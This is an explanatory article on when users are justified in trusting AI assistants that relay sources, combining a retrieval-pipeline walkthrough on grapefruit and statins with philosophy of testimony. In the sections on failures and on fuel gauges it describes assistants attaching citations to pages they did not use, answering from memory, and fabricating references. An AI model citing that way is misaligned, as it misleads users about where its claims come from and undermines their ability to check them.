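# When to trust an AI assistant that reports what other sources say

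## How an AI assistant reports what others have said

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical model trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the summaries above Google's search results use the same technology. The first popular assistants answered only from what the model had learned in training. Current ones often search the web first, write an answer from the pages they find, and attach links to those pages. Someone who believes such an answer is usually trusting both a source, such as a newspaper, a government agency or a scientist, and the assistant's account of it.

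### Testimony, sources and relays

People learn most of what they know about history, science and one another from what others tell them. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any statement that a person or institution offers as true and that others can learn from. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a friend who tells you that your favorite team won last night's game. You know the friend is a reliable sports reporter and have no reason for doubt, so you believe it and are clearly justified. Your justification would be much less clear if a stranger had told you the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive grounds for thinking a speaker reliable, or may believe the speaker until some reason for doubt turns up. Both sides accept that a reason to doubt a claim or its source can remove the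 justification for believing it. A reason that does this is called a defeater. You would have one if you learned that your friend had confused last night's game with last week's.

Now suppose the friend missed the game and is repeating what a colleague said at work. The colleague is the source, whose statement you end up believing, and the friend is a relay, which can be anyone or anything that passes on a source's statement. The score you hear could now be wrong in two ways, because the colleague may have misread it or the friend may have misheard. In telling you the score, your friend may also vouch for it, as human relays often do. Vouching means accepting responsibility for the statement's truth, so you can complain to your friend if it turns out to be false. It is much less obvious whether an AI assistant can vouch for anything.

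### From question to cited answer

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that fetches documents for a question and adds them to its input before writing an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, divides the work into a retrieval phase, in which a search system finds relevant documents, and a generation phase, in which the model writes a reply. Products differ in the details, but a simple example shows the usual steps. A user who takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, asks an assistant whether the medicine is safe with grapefruit juice.

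First the system turns the question into search queries. People's questions can be long, vague, or clear only from what they typed earlier, so the model commonly rewrites them as shorter queries, such as "atorvastatin grapefruit interaction". The wording affects the results, so a query that mentions only "statins" will tend to return pages about statins in general.

A search engine then fetches candidate pages and ranks them largely by how well they match the query, so an unreliable page can still rank high. Hagen and colleagues observe that researchers originally developed retrieval models for human users, and a human scanning ten links can skip a dubious site. With a retrieval-augmented assistant, software usually makes most of that selection before the user sees anything.

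Next, the system adds text from the top-ranked pages, either whole pages or passages, to the model's input along with the question. In a talk that Hagen and colleagues summarize, Qingyao Ai of Tsinghua University noted that a longer input costs more to process and can degrade the model's performance, which gives developers a reason to prefer passages. Adding this text doesn't change the model, which still has what it learned in training, stored in its parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). The model can therefore draw on both the fetched text and its training, and a sentence in its answer may not show which one it came from.

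The model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and each choice depends on the question, the fetched text and the answer so far. It may paraphrase a page, merge several pages into one sentence, or leave out most of a page. Users want this because it saves them from reading the pages themselves.

An AI assistant's citations are added either as it writes or afterward. In the first case, the model predicts a citation marker, such as a number in brackets, the same way it predicts the words around it. According to van Dort and Heuss's *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), many leading systems work this way. In the second case, another program compares the finished sentences with the pages and attaches a link wherever a page seems to support a sentence. A common method is natural language inference, which estimates whether the page (the premise) entails the sentence (the hypothesis). Van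 Dort and Heuss point out that this kind of comparison can establish that a page could support a sentence, but not that the sentence came from the page.

For the question about atorvastatin, suppose the search finds *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. The page lists atorvastatin and simvastatin as examples of statins with which the juice can cause problems. An enzyme called CYP3A4 helps to partly break down many drugs in the small intestine. Grapefruit juice can block the enzyme, so more of the drug enters the blood and stays in the body longer. With certain statins, drinking a lot of juice raises the risk of liver and muscle damage. The severity varies with the person, the drug and the amount of juice, and the agency advises readers to ask a doctor or pharmacist about their own case.

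A good answer would tell the user that grapefruit juice can raise the amount of atorvastatin in the blood, that the risk depends partly on how much juice they drink, and that a pharmacist can advise. It would link to the FDA's page as the source of what the assistant is relaying.

### Five places where reliance can fail

Even in an exchange this small, the user's reliance can fail at five points.

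The source itself may be wrong, and experts differ about this drug. The Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter quotes David Greenblatt, a professor of pharmacology at Tufts University who has studied these interactions, as saying that simvastatin is the only statin for which grapefruit juice might be of concern. LeWine, in *Do I need to avoid grapefruit if I am on a statin?* (Harvard Health Publishing), takes a position between Greenblatt's and the FDA's, saying that a person on a low dose of atorvastatin who occasionally has a little of the fruit or juice is likely fine. If Greenblatt is right, an assistant that reports the FDA's page accurately still passes on a needless warning. More careful reporting would not help, because the user would need a second source or an assistant that mentioned the disagreement.

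The assistant may also rely on an unsuitable source, since a juice seller's blog or an old forum thread might match the search query better than the FDA's page does. A source is suitable if it is a credible kind of source for the question asked, so the same page can be suitable for one question but not another. A juice company's website is a reasonable place to learn how much sugar is in the carton but a poor place to learn how the juice affects a cholesterol drug. A suitable source can still be wrong, and the forum thread may happen to be right where the agency is not, but a user with nothing else to go on has much better reason to believe the agency.

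Summarizing may also alter the statement. The FDA's page warns that grapefruit juice interacts with "some" statins, and adds below its list that the juice does not affect every drug in the categories it names. If the system cuts the text off after the list, the model never receives that caveat. Suppose the assistant writes "statins interact with grapefruit juice". LeWine names three statins that grapefruit does not affect (rosuvastatin, pravastatin and pitavastatin), and a reader who takes one of them would give up grapefruit unnecessarily. The user on atorvastatin would miss the hint that a doctor might be able to prescribe an alternative.

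A summary can even reverse a source's meaning. The FDA says that grapefruit juice lets less of the antihistamine fexofenadine into the blood, so the drug may not work as well. If an AI assistant cited the FDA for the claim that grapefruit juice raises the level of every drug it affects, it would credit the agency with the opposite of what the agency says about fexofenadine. Crediting a source with something it did not say, or crediting the wrong source, is called misattribution.

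A citation may point to the wrong page. The sentence about atorvastatin might be accurate, and might even come from the FDA's page, while the link leads to the agency's advice on another medicine. That citation lacks support, because the cited page does not contain the information in the answer. (Van Dort and Heuss call support "citation correctness", and other researchers call it "fidelity".) In the extreme case, a fabricated reference, the cited work or page does not exist. A wrong citation is generally the easiest of the five failures to catch, provided the user opens the link and reads far enough to notice.

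Finally, the model may have answered from memory, which means it produced the claim from its training and not from the retrieved pages, even if it attached a citation. The interaction between grapefruit and statins is often discussed, so a model may well have learned the standard warning in training. It could write the warning from memory and add the FDA's link because the page is in the input and fits. A user who opens the link finds the warning and has no reason to suspect that the model answered from memory. Van Dort and Heuss also use a question about drug interactions to illustrate this possibility.

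Whether an AI assistant used the page it cites matters even when the claim is true and the page confirms it, partly because pages change. If the FDA revised its advice last week, an answer that drew on the page would reflect the revision, while an answer from memory might not, and both could carry the same link. Causal faithfulness is therefore a stricter standard than support. A citation is causally faithful when the cited page supports the claim and also influenced the model to make it. A reader can check for support by opening the page, but can't reliably judge causal faithfulness from the answer, since a model can produce identical text either way. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that researchers have to look inside the model to assess it.

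These failures are largely independent of one another. A claim can be fully supported by its source and still be false because the source is mistaken, and a true claim can link to a page that never mentions it. An overall verdict on whether assistants are trustworthy therefore doesn't much help a person judging one particular answer. Calibrated trust would help more, meaning trust that is high for the claims where the assistant is reliable and low for those where it is not. In the grapefruit case, a user with calibrated trust would readily accept a warning about simvastatin, on which the FDA, LeWine and Greenblatt agree, and would hesitate over one about atorvastatin, on which they differ. Giving every sentence the same 90 percent confidence would not be calibrated trust in this sense, even for an assistant that is right nine times in ten, because the false sentence would get as much trust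 as the true ones.

### How many people get information this way

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30 percent said they did not, and 10 percent were unsure. About half of US adults use chatbots. The most common use Pew listed is searching for information, at 42 percent of all adults, while 20 percent seek medical advice from chatbots and 13 percent get news from them.

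Questions like the one about grapefruit juice are common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a second Pew survey, from June 2026, which found that 34 percent of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms.

Google reports the largest user numbers worldwide. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and that AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, had more than 1 billion. News is still a minority use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year across the countries it surveys.

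The figures for chatbots probably overstate how much people rely on relayed sources, because a chatbot can answer without searching. The figures for search summaries are more relevant, though people do not necessarily believe the summaries they read.

### The question and the evidence

When is a user justified in believing a claim because an assistant reports that some source made it? Part of the answer has to come from philosophy. Philosophers ask whether knowledge can pass through an intermediary that lacks it, and whether an assistant is more like a witness or an instrument. Probability theory helps determine how likely a relayed claim is to be true and when checking it is worth the effort. The rest of the answer is empirical. Auditors open the pages that deployed assistants cite and check whether the claims appear there, and other researchers compare summaries with the originals. Experiments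 on models test whether the answer came from the cited page, and experiments on users test whether citations lead people to trust the right answers. Observation and surveys show how often users check claims and whom they blame for errors. Case reports trace false attributions and planted pages, and record who was held responsible. Researchers also test ways to bring people's trust into line with what an assistant gets right.

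## Philosophical arguments: can knowledge pass through a relay that does not have it?

A friend tells you not to touch a plant because it is poison oak. When you ask how the friend knows, the answer might be that Suneet said so, a neighbor who knows a little about plants, or that Margae did, who has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this species. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses these two conversations to show that a belief based on an expert's word is better supported than one based on a layman's. But your friend spoke to Margae and you didn't, so you benefit from Margae's authority only if your friend's report can pass it on to you.

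Someone who reads in an AI assistant's answer that the FDA warns against taking simvastatin with grapefruit juice is in the same position, except that your friend understands and believes the warning about the plant, and the assistant may not understand or believe the one it relays. Philosophers dispute whether an assistant knows or believes anything, so it is safest to assume here that it doesn't. Whether its summary can still carry the source's authority affects how readers should weigh it. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces whatever other reasons the hearer had, while critics would add it to those reasons as a very strong one. If a summary carried its source's authority in Zagzebski's sense, readers would have to set aside their own reasons because of a program's paraphrase.

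### The transmission view

On the transmission view, testimony passes knowledge from one person to another but cannot create it. According to the view's sufficiency half, if a speaker knows something and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word, with no unanswered reason for doubt (an "undefeated defeater"), the hearer comes to know it too. According to the necessity half, the hearer can know it on the speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare testimony on this view to a bar tab. If you have no money, someone else can pay for you, but not someone who is also broke. Defenders also appeal to memory, since you can't remember today that the bakery is closed if you never knew it.

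Taken strictly, the necessity half implies that if an AI assistant knows nothing, nobody can come to know anything on its word, however careful the agency behind it has been.

*On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel, 2014) describes a case in which Rupert has laryngitis and a broken internet connection. His eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider and repeats the instructions to Rupert without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the router. Rupert gained knowledge that Ian plainly lacked. Defenders of the necessity half, the claim that speakers must know something to pass on knowledge of it by testimony, can reply that Ian gave no testimony and that Rupert learned from the provider. On this view, Ian passed on hearsay, meaning that he repeated someone's words without taking any view of their reliability, much as a voice-message machine would.

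An assistant that copies out the FDA's sentence looks a lot like Ian, and its ignorance then matters no more than a telephone's. But assistants seldom stop at copying, and the more they select and reword, the less the comparison with an answering machine helps. (Whether an assistant counts as a testifier is a separate question. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows that systems unable to make assertions might still transmit knowledge, only in a different way.)

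### Lackey's counterexamples

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued against both halves of the view using imagined cases. The best known concerns Stella, a devout creationist who teaches fourth grade. Stella thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes, and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this herself, and since knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know it. Yet the children seem to learn it from her. If they do, the necessity half is false. Unlike Ian, Stella understands the material and presents it as an expert would, so it is hard to dismiss her as an answering machine.

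Baggio (2025), in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, replaces Stella with HealthBot-X, an imaginary diagnostic program that has no beliefs and suggests a rare neurological disorder that a patient's doctors had missed. Baggio argues that the two cases have the same structure, and that a speaker's competence depends on how well it fills its role within a set of reliable practices, whatever it believes. One objection is that Stella and the program are mere conduits for the real sources. Baggio borrows two replies from Lackey. First, even if the author of Stella's textbook were also a creationist, we would still think children could learn from the book. Second, we would credit Stella with teaching the lesson if she believed it, so withholding credit because she doesn't begs the question.

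The replies are more convincing for Stella than for an assistant reporting a web page. HealthBot-X arrived at a diagnosis that nobody had stated, whereas an assistant that reports the FDA's warning is passing on what someone else said. The diagnosis is also a weak example of learning from a machine's word alone, because the doctors could confirm it with an antibody test. Still, Baggio's main point holds despite these doubts. If the children's knowledge doesn't depend on Stella's beliefs, an assistant's lack of beliefs doesn't by itself prevent it from passing on knowledge.

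In a second case against the necessity half, the speaker's belief is unjustified. Persia's eye doctor warns her that some drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. The doctor is wrong this time, but Persia has no reason to think so. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the parking lot, and later tells her friend Fred about it. The warning is a defeater for her belief, so Persia doesn't know there was a badger. But her eyes were working perfectly, and Fred, who has never heard of the drops, has good reason to trust her. Lackey concludes that Fred does know there was a badger.

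Lackey argues against the sufficiency half with the case of a hearer who cannot help trusting. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truthfully and with excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes it, but he would have believed it just as firmly with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking, so he doesn't know it. Graham and Bachman doubt that the case does much to weaken the sufficiency claim, since its defenders never thought a hearer could gain knowledge by accepting testimony irrationally. On either view, a person who would accept whatever an assistant wrote doesn't gain knowledge from it, even when the assistant is right.

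Two of Lackey's less famous cases fit retrieval-augmented assistants more closely. In one, Jill truthfully tells Phil that she saw an orca while boating, but she is promoting a whale-watching business and would have said so even if she hadn't seen one. Jill knows that she saw an orca and Phil's belief is true, yet it seems wrong to say that Phil knows. An assistant that answers from memory and attaches a link to the FDA resembles Jill, since it would have given the same warning whatever the agency now said. The user has not learned anything through the FDA's knowledge, which is a philosophical reason to care about causal faithfulness.

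In the other case, Pierre, new to Chicago, asks a passerby for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, Zoe, knows the way and answers honestly. But she is the only reliable person in that part of town, and Pierre could just as easily have asked one of the liars or incompetents around her. Lackey concludes that Pierre doesn't know where the tower is. If a search engine returns one sound page among a dozen bad ones, and the model reads the sound one only because of luck in the ranking, the user is in Pierre's position even when the model's summary is flawless.

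All of these arguments depend on readers sharing a verdict about an invented case, and not everyone does. Robert Audi, for example, thinks that in cases like Stella's the hearer may be treating the speaker's words as a reliable sign, the way one might forecast rain from the behavior of cows. The hearer could gain knowledge this way, but in Audi's view it would not be knowledge by testimony. Both sides accept that someone can learn from a speaker who doesn't know, and this matters more than the label to a person deciding whether to believe an assistant.

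### Does the first speaker have to know?

Many defenders of the transmission view have responded to Stella by weakening the necessity half. In one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attribute to Michael Dummett, Paul Faulkner and others, a hearer at the end of a chain of testimony knows something only if the first speaker knew it by some means other than testimony. The speakers in between need not know it. Faulkner says that Stella is the source of the children's belief but not of their knowledge, which comes from the biologists whose work her notes draw on. Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, agrees that Stella does not refute the orthodox view, but rejects that view on other grounds.

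This repair suits AI assistants very well. The FDA knows that grapefruit juice can cause problems with simvastatin, the assistant reports it, and the user comes to know it. Like Stella, the assistant can pass on the knowledge without having it.

It does require someone at the start of the chain, and when the source is an agency, it isn't obvious who that is. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a 2002 report by the United Nations Population Commission, whose 47 members had divided up the research. Before the report came out, no single member believed the claim that combined the trends for North, Central and South America, or had evidence for all of it. If the Commission knew it, a group can know something that none of its members knows. Assistants combine claims like this all the time, taking half a sentence from one site and half from another, but the sites don't form a group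 that could know the result.

A claim the model writes from memory raises a different problem, though it may well come from something a pharmacologist once knew and wrote down. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a language model as inheriting the products of testimony without the standing of someone who takes part in the practice. On this account, the model's origin in human texts supports a claim only if sensitivity to correction survives training. The paper predicts that the general patterns of a practice will survive more consistently than the identity of sources or the reasons for doubt that accompanied a claim. A user could then receive a claim that originated with someone who knew it, but with a citation that names somebody else.

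Lackey, Graham, and Carter and Nickel go further and argue that listeners can gain knowledge even if the first speaker lacks it. In Graham's example, a creationist schoolteacher, Mr. Jones, has mastered the fossil record in order to teach evolution properly. On a field trip he finds a fossil and correctly tells the children that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. Nobody had known this before, and Mr. Jones doesn't believe it, so the children are the first to know.

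Carter and Nickel worried that a critic could dismiss Mr. Jones because he isn't a practicing scientist. They first tried a creationist researcher whose fossils prove that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but that claim is in every biology textbook, so a knowledgeable source is easy to find. To avoid this problem, their final version uses three gifted physicists who share a religious belief that the existence of a certain particle would contradict. One observes the particle and writes a paper, the other two repeat the experiment as referees, and *Nature* publishes the result. None of the three believes it, and neither does Stella, who now teaches an elective physics class and reports the finding to her students. It seems perverse to deny that the students learn something that a leading journal has published and experts have replicated.

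Sebastian Kletzl has proposed a solution that deserves more attention for assistants than it has had for schoolteachers. He suggests that when Stella states a scientific result, she is really saying "according to the experts, this is so", because that is how she would defend it if asked. She does know what the experts say. Carter and Nickel answer that students in a science class take away the result itself, without the "according to", and that the physicists who published the finding didn't hold it as their view anyway.

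An assistant that writes "according to the FDA" and adds a link does explicitly what Kletzl thinks Stella does implicitly, so Carter and Nickel's complaint about the classroom largely no longer applies. But the original problem recurs, because Kletzl's principle is that a hearer can learn from a relay what a source said only if the relay knows what the source said. An assistant that knows nothing about grapefruit presumably doesn't know what the FDA has said about it either. Rewording the claim as a report makes it more modest and easier to check, but doesn't give the assistant that knowledge.

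Tyler Burge once defended the requirement on first speakers, but he now holds that the knowledge may be spread across the whole chain. Mathematical proofs and scientific explanations often work this way, since no single person has mastered every part. Carter and Nickel find this move dogmatic. They argue that a scientific instrument that reports its readings in ordinary sentences can give its users knowledge without anyone having to say that the instrument knows, and they see no reason to insist on a collective knower when people do the reporting. Burge's view makes sense of the ordinary case, in which the agency's pharmacologists know the facts and the assistant contributes only the wording. It is less helpful when the sentence is a mixture that nobody in the chain has checked.

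### Reliability in place of knowledge

Lackey and Graham both concluded from their cases that a hearer needs a reliable channel, and that testimony can therefore generate knowledge that nobody had before. Lackey thinks the speaker's statement must be reliable, while Graham thinks the hearer's understanding of it must be. In *Testimonial Knowledge*, Graham (2016) starts from the premise that knowledge is at least true belief held on a safe basis, meaning that someone who formed the belief that way would not easily be wrong.

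Reliabilism is more favorable to AI assistants than any other theory because it sets no requirements for their minds. But it does require them to perform reliably, which users are poorly placed to judge. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one highway, and Umar, who isn't, tells you that another is clear. You have no reason to trust one over the other. Some reliabilist views imply that you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Critics find this absurd because nothing in your own situation distinguishes the two. Many people regularly face the same situation with two AI assistants.

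The objection is stronger against claims about justification than against claims about knowledge, as an example from Sanford Goldberg helps to show. Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he has made it up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma is equally sensible in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first. A user who believes a true sentence that a normally accurate assistant has made up is in Wilma's second situation, and doesn't know that the sentence is true despite having done nothing wrong.

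### Inheriting the source's evidence

According to the inheritance view, when you are justified in believing something on a speaker's word, the speaker's evidence justifies your belief. David Owens gives the example of someone who proves a theorem and tells you the result. Your belief then rests on the proof, even if you couldn't follow any of it. In the same way, a patient's belief from reading the FDA's page would rest on the pharmacologists' studies.

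Burge's 1993 paper "Content Preservation" argues that accepting what others say can work like memory in a long piece of reasoning, which keeps an earlier result available without adding to the case for it. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's definition of a "purely preservative" process, one that contributes no subject matter or justification of its own and only keeps a thought, with its epistemic standing, available for use. A relay of this kind would need no knowledge, because it would add nothing that needed justifying. An assistant that quotes a page exactly comes close. One that condenses three pages into a sentence has to judge what the pages amount to, and if it judges badly, the evidence behind them no longer supports the sentence.

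There are also objections to inheritance itself. Persia's case is one, since Fred seems justified in believing in the badger although Persia, with the doctor's warning in mind, was not. Another involves two detectives investigating the theft of some curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph stole it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth stole it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You are surely justified in believing them. But if you had inherited their evidence, you would have strong evidence against both Steph and Seth, which together wouldn't support the claim that there was only one thief.

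The detective example is far-fetched, but the same problem is fairly ordinary in summaries. An assistant might report that two laboratories agree that a single food caused an outbreak of illness, when one had traced it to lettuce and the other to bean sprouts. Anyone who read both reports would notice the conflict at once, but someone who read only the summary would have every reason to be reassured by the apparent agreement. The detective example therefore counts against the claim that evidence travels with testimony, and it also shows how much readers lose when a relay reports conclusions without the grounds.

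### Guarantees and eavesdroppers

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, who defend the assurance view, think that treating testimony as evidence leaves out what is special about being told something. A speaker who tells you that the ice cream shop is open invites you to take her word for it. She intends you to gain a reason to believe her by recognizing that she is offering you one. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the shop, even if they didn't mean to leave it. An assurance counts as a reason only because the speaker meant to give it, so, on this argument, it isn't a kind of evidence. Unlike someone who leaves a fingerprint, the speaker also vouches for what she says, so you may have a right to complain if it is false.

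Lackey uses the case of an eavesdropper to object to the view that a speaker's assurance helps justify a listener's belief. Evelyn overhears your friend tell you that the shop is open. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief could be any better supported than hers. Some defenders of the view now add that the speaker must also be reliable. Lackey replies that once the account requires reliability, it is no longer clear how the assurance helps justify belief.

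Readers of a summary may be more like you or more like Evelyn, depending on whom the source was addressing. The FDA addresses its consumer pages to the public, which includes people who use AI assistants. If the assistant quotes the page and names the agency, the user can recognize who is offering the assurance and accept it, much as one can accept a promise in a letter that someone else reads aloud. A bare sentence with a citation number makes this harder, because the user may not notice that anyone in particular is vouching for it. The author of a leaked memo was addressing only a few colleagues, so everyone who reads about it through an assistant is an eavesdropper.

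Even a guarantee to the whole public covers only what the guarantor said. If an assistant drops the FDA's word "some" and a patient on pravastatin gives up grapefruit as a result, the patient has no complaint against the agency. But if Evelyn can know that the shop is open without any assurance, a reader who gets the agency's statement intact can know what it says about simvastatin. The lack of a guarantee affects only whom the reader can hold accountable.

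### What has to survive the relay

None of these theories lets a user gain knowledge of the agency's warning from a summary that has turned it into a different claim. Transmission and inheritance theories require the same content at each end, and so does the assurance theory, for the reason just given. Reliability theories are slightly more permissive in principle. Lackey imagines a woman, Bertha, whose brain lesions make her mistake deer for horses and then consistently lie by reporting deer. Her listeners can learn about deer from her. But her lie has to undo her mistake exactly and reliably, and nobody should expect a careless paraphrase to correct an earlier error that way.

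How closely a relayed claim must match the original is less settled. Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, says the dominant view is that the hearer comes to know exactly what the speaker said, and argues that this simple model runs into a dilemma. A summary can leave out most of a page and still be faithful to it, but it must preserve whatever the user ends up believing and the qualifications that keep it true, which are often small words like "some". How often assistants drop these qualifications has to be measured.

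The user must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes distinguish doubts a hearer actually has from doubts the hearer ought to have, given the available evidence. Either kind can remove justification. A user who has seen an assistant invent references may trust its next one without any doubt and still have a defeater, because the user ought to doubt it.

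Burge's work bears on how far an ordinary user may trust an assistant without positive reasons to do so. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) places Burge among those who think a hearer may believe a speaker until a reason for doubt turns up. On Burge's view, this entitlement depends on people's statements being reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which humans acquired and learned language. A hearer can keep the entitlement outside those conditions if they have no reason to think the conditions have changed. Text from a language model arguably falls outside them, and most people who use an assistant know they are reading a program's output. That knowledge need not defeat the entitlement, but it makes it harder for users to claim they had no reason to think conditions had changed.

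Relays can also hide defeaters. If a page carries a notice that its advice is under review and the assistant omits it, the user, like Fred, is unaware of a reason for doubt. Fred came to know about the badger only because the warning about Persia's eyes was mistaken. He would have believed her just as readily if the drops had worked as the doctor said.

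## Philosophical arguments: is the assistant a witness, an instrument or neither?

Burge argues that people are entitled to believe what others tell them without positive reasons for doing so. This entitlement extends to an AI assistant's answers only if they are testimony, or close enough to it for the same rule to apply. Some philosophers think they are. Others group assistants with thermometers and fuel gauges, which people trust because they have worked well in the past, and a few want a new category. The classification affects who is responsible for an error and what a user needs before believing an answer.

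### Whether a machine can testify

Christopher Green thinks machines can testify. If a belief from a machine has the same content as one from a person, draws on the same abilities in the hearer and feels the same to acquire, Green sees no reason to classify it differently. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that this blurs a distinction most of the field relies on. Philosophers usually assume that a testifier intends to tell someone something, answers for its truth, and can be trusted in the sense that it could betray you.

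In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base their argument on the second of these assumptions, answering for the truth. They start from the common view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does, and add the philosopher Robert Brandom's claim that asserting something is an action. People who assert something commit themselves to defending it with reasons and to acting as if it were true. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favorite toy and leave. The child does not understand what the words commit a speaker to, and so cannot really mean them. If asserting requires responsibility and machines cannot bear it, then machines cannot assert, and their output is not testimony.

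Brandom also imagines a parrot whose trainer has taught it to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot does this reliably, so someone who hears it can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. But the parrot has no idea that a red thing is colored, that it can't also be green, or that a red light means stop. Sparrow and Flenady say that AI outputs are like these squawks.

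Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it. The parrot example seems to support a weaker claim. A listener who has watched the parrot be right for years has an excellent reason to expect something red. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, but add that the listener is responsible for drawing the inference. So their argument is more about who must answer for a belief than about whether the belief is reasonable. It also depends on a disputed theory of meaning, which they acknowledge by citing a book by Cappelen and Dever that attributes content to AI outputs.

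Their account of vouching is useful even to someone who rejects the theory. They think someone has usually vouched for a machine before anyone relies on it, which is why few people notice the gap. To vouch legitimately, a person usually needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, though not a full explanation of how it works. Observing it over time may be enough. The person also needs standing with others, such as membership of a profession or a record of sound judgment. The community can withdraw its acceptance later, much as judges revise precedents.

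An assistant that cites the FDA leaves less unvouched for than one that cites nothing, because the agency has vouched for its warning about simvastatin and can defend it. But no one has yet vouched that the assistant reported the warning accurately. A pharmacist who had spent a year comparing the assistant's answers with official drug pages could reasonably vouch for its accuracy, at least on questions about drugs, but a user who had tried it twice could not. A developer that tells users to check anything important has declined to vouch for any particular answer.

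*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint. People who assert something stake their reputation on it and can answer follow-up questions, which lets others trace a claim to its origin. In the essay's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both heard it from Eve. An assistant that cites two news sites which rewrote the same press release creates the same appearance of independent agreement. Its links let a reader start to trace the claim, but the reader may have to look well beyond the cited pages to find that both articles came from one press release.

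### Treating answers as readings

If an assistant is an instrument, its answers are readings, and the user should ask how accurate its past readings have been. According to Freiman, Ernest Sosa holds that people may trust their senses by default, because evolution has given them working ones, but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. They usually get it by using the instrument repeatedly and finding that its results are correct. According to Iizuka's *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024), Sosa also lets people rely on what others say about the instrument, and requires that it actually be reliable in the situation.

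In Alan Millar's example of a fuel gauge, the needle points to half because the tank is half full. If the needle were stuck there, it would still be right whenever the tank happened to be half full, and a driver looking at the dial could not tell that it was stuck. An assistant that answers from memory and attaches the FDA's link is like the stuck gauge. Its citations could pass a long run of checks even though none of its answers came from the cited pages.

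Freiman objects that all such accounts assess the device and the user's eyesight but ignore what the sentence says. This seems answerable, since a user can treat a sentence as a reading and still ask whether it is true. It is harder to decide which readings count towards the same track record. A thermometer measures one quantity, but an assistant answers questions about drugs, football and tax law. The pages it finds can change from day to day, and its developer may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. Fifty good answers about medicines are decent evidence that the next one will be good, provided the system hasn't changed much, but they are poor evidence about an answer on a tax deduction.

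### A third category

In 2023, Freiman proposed calling what people learn from these systems "technology-based beliefs". Such beliefs come from a non-human source, as instrument readings do, but their content comes in sentences, as testimony does. Iizuka points out that the proposal lacked any account of when such beliefs are justified.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives a fuller definition. A system delivers AI-testimony when three conditions hold:

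- Its output states a proposition, or people who share its conventions can infer one.
- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads. It also excludes a phone that reads out your brother's text message, because the message is his testimony. But Freiman does count Helen, a virtual assistant that answered questions about COVID-19. On June 21, 2021, Helen could report that the world had administered 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses, citing the World Health Organization's dashboard. No person had composed that report or decided to send it.

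Helen relays one source, but most assistants both quote sources and merge them. An assistant that quotes the FDA word for word is much like the phone reading out your brother's message. If its next sentence merges the FDA's advice with a hospital's, no person composed that sentence, and Freiman's definition of AI-testimony applies. A single paragraph can therefore contain both human testimony and AI-testimony, often cited in the same style.

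A more serious weakness is that the definition doesn't require the system to be reliable. For someone to gain knowledge by AI-testimony, Freiman adds only that the claim must be true, so the definition as written would count a lucky fabrication as a source of knowledge. Freiman wants to trace responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how to divide it among them. The category describes quite well what assistants do, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe one.

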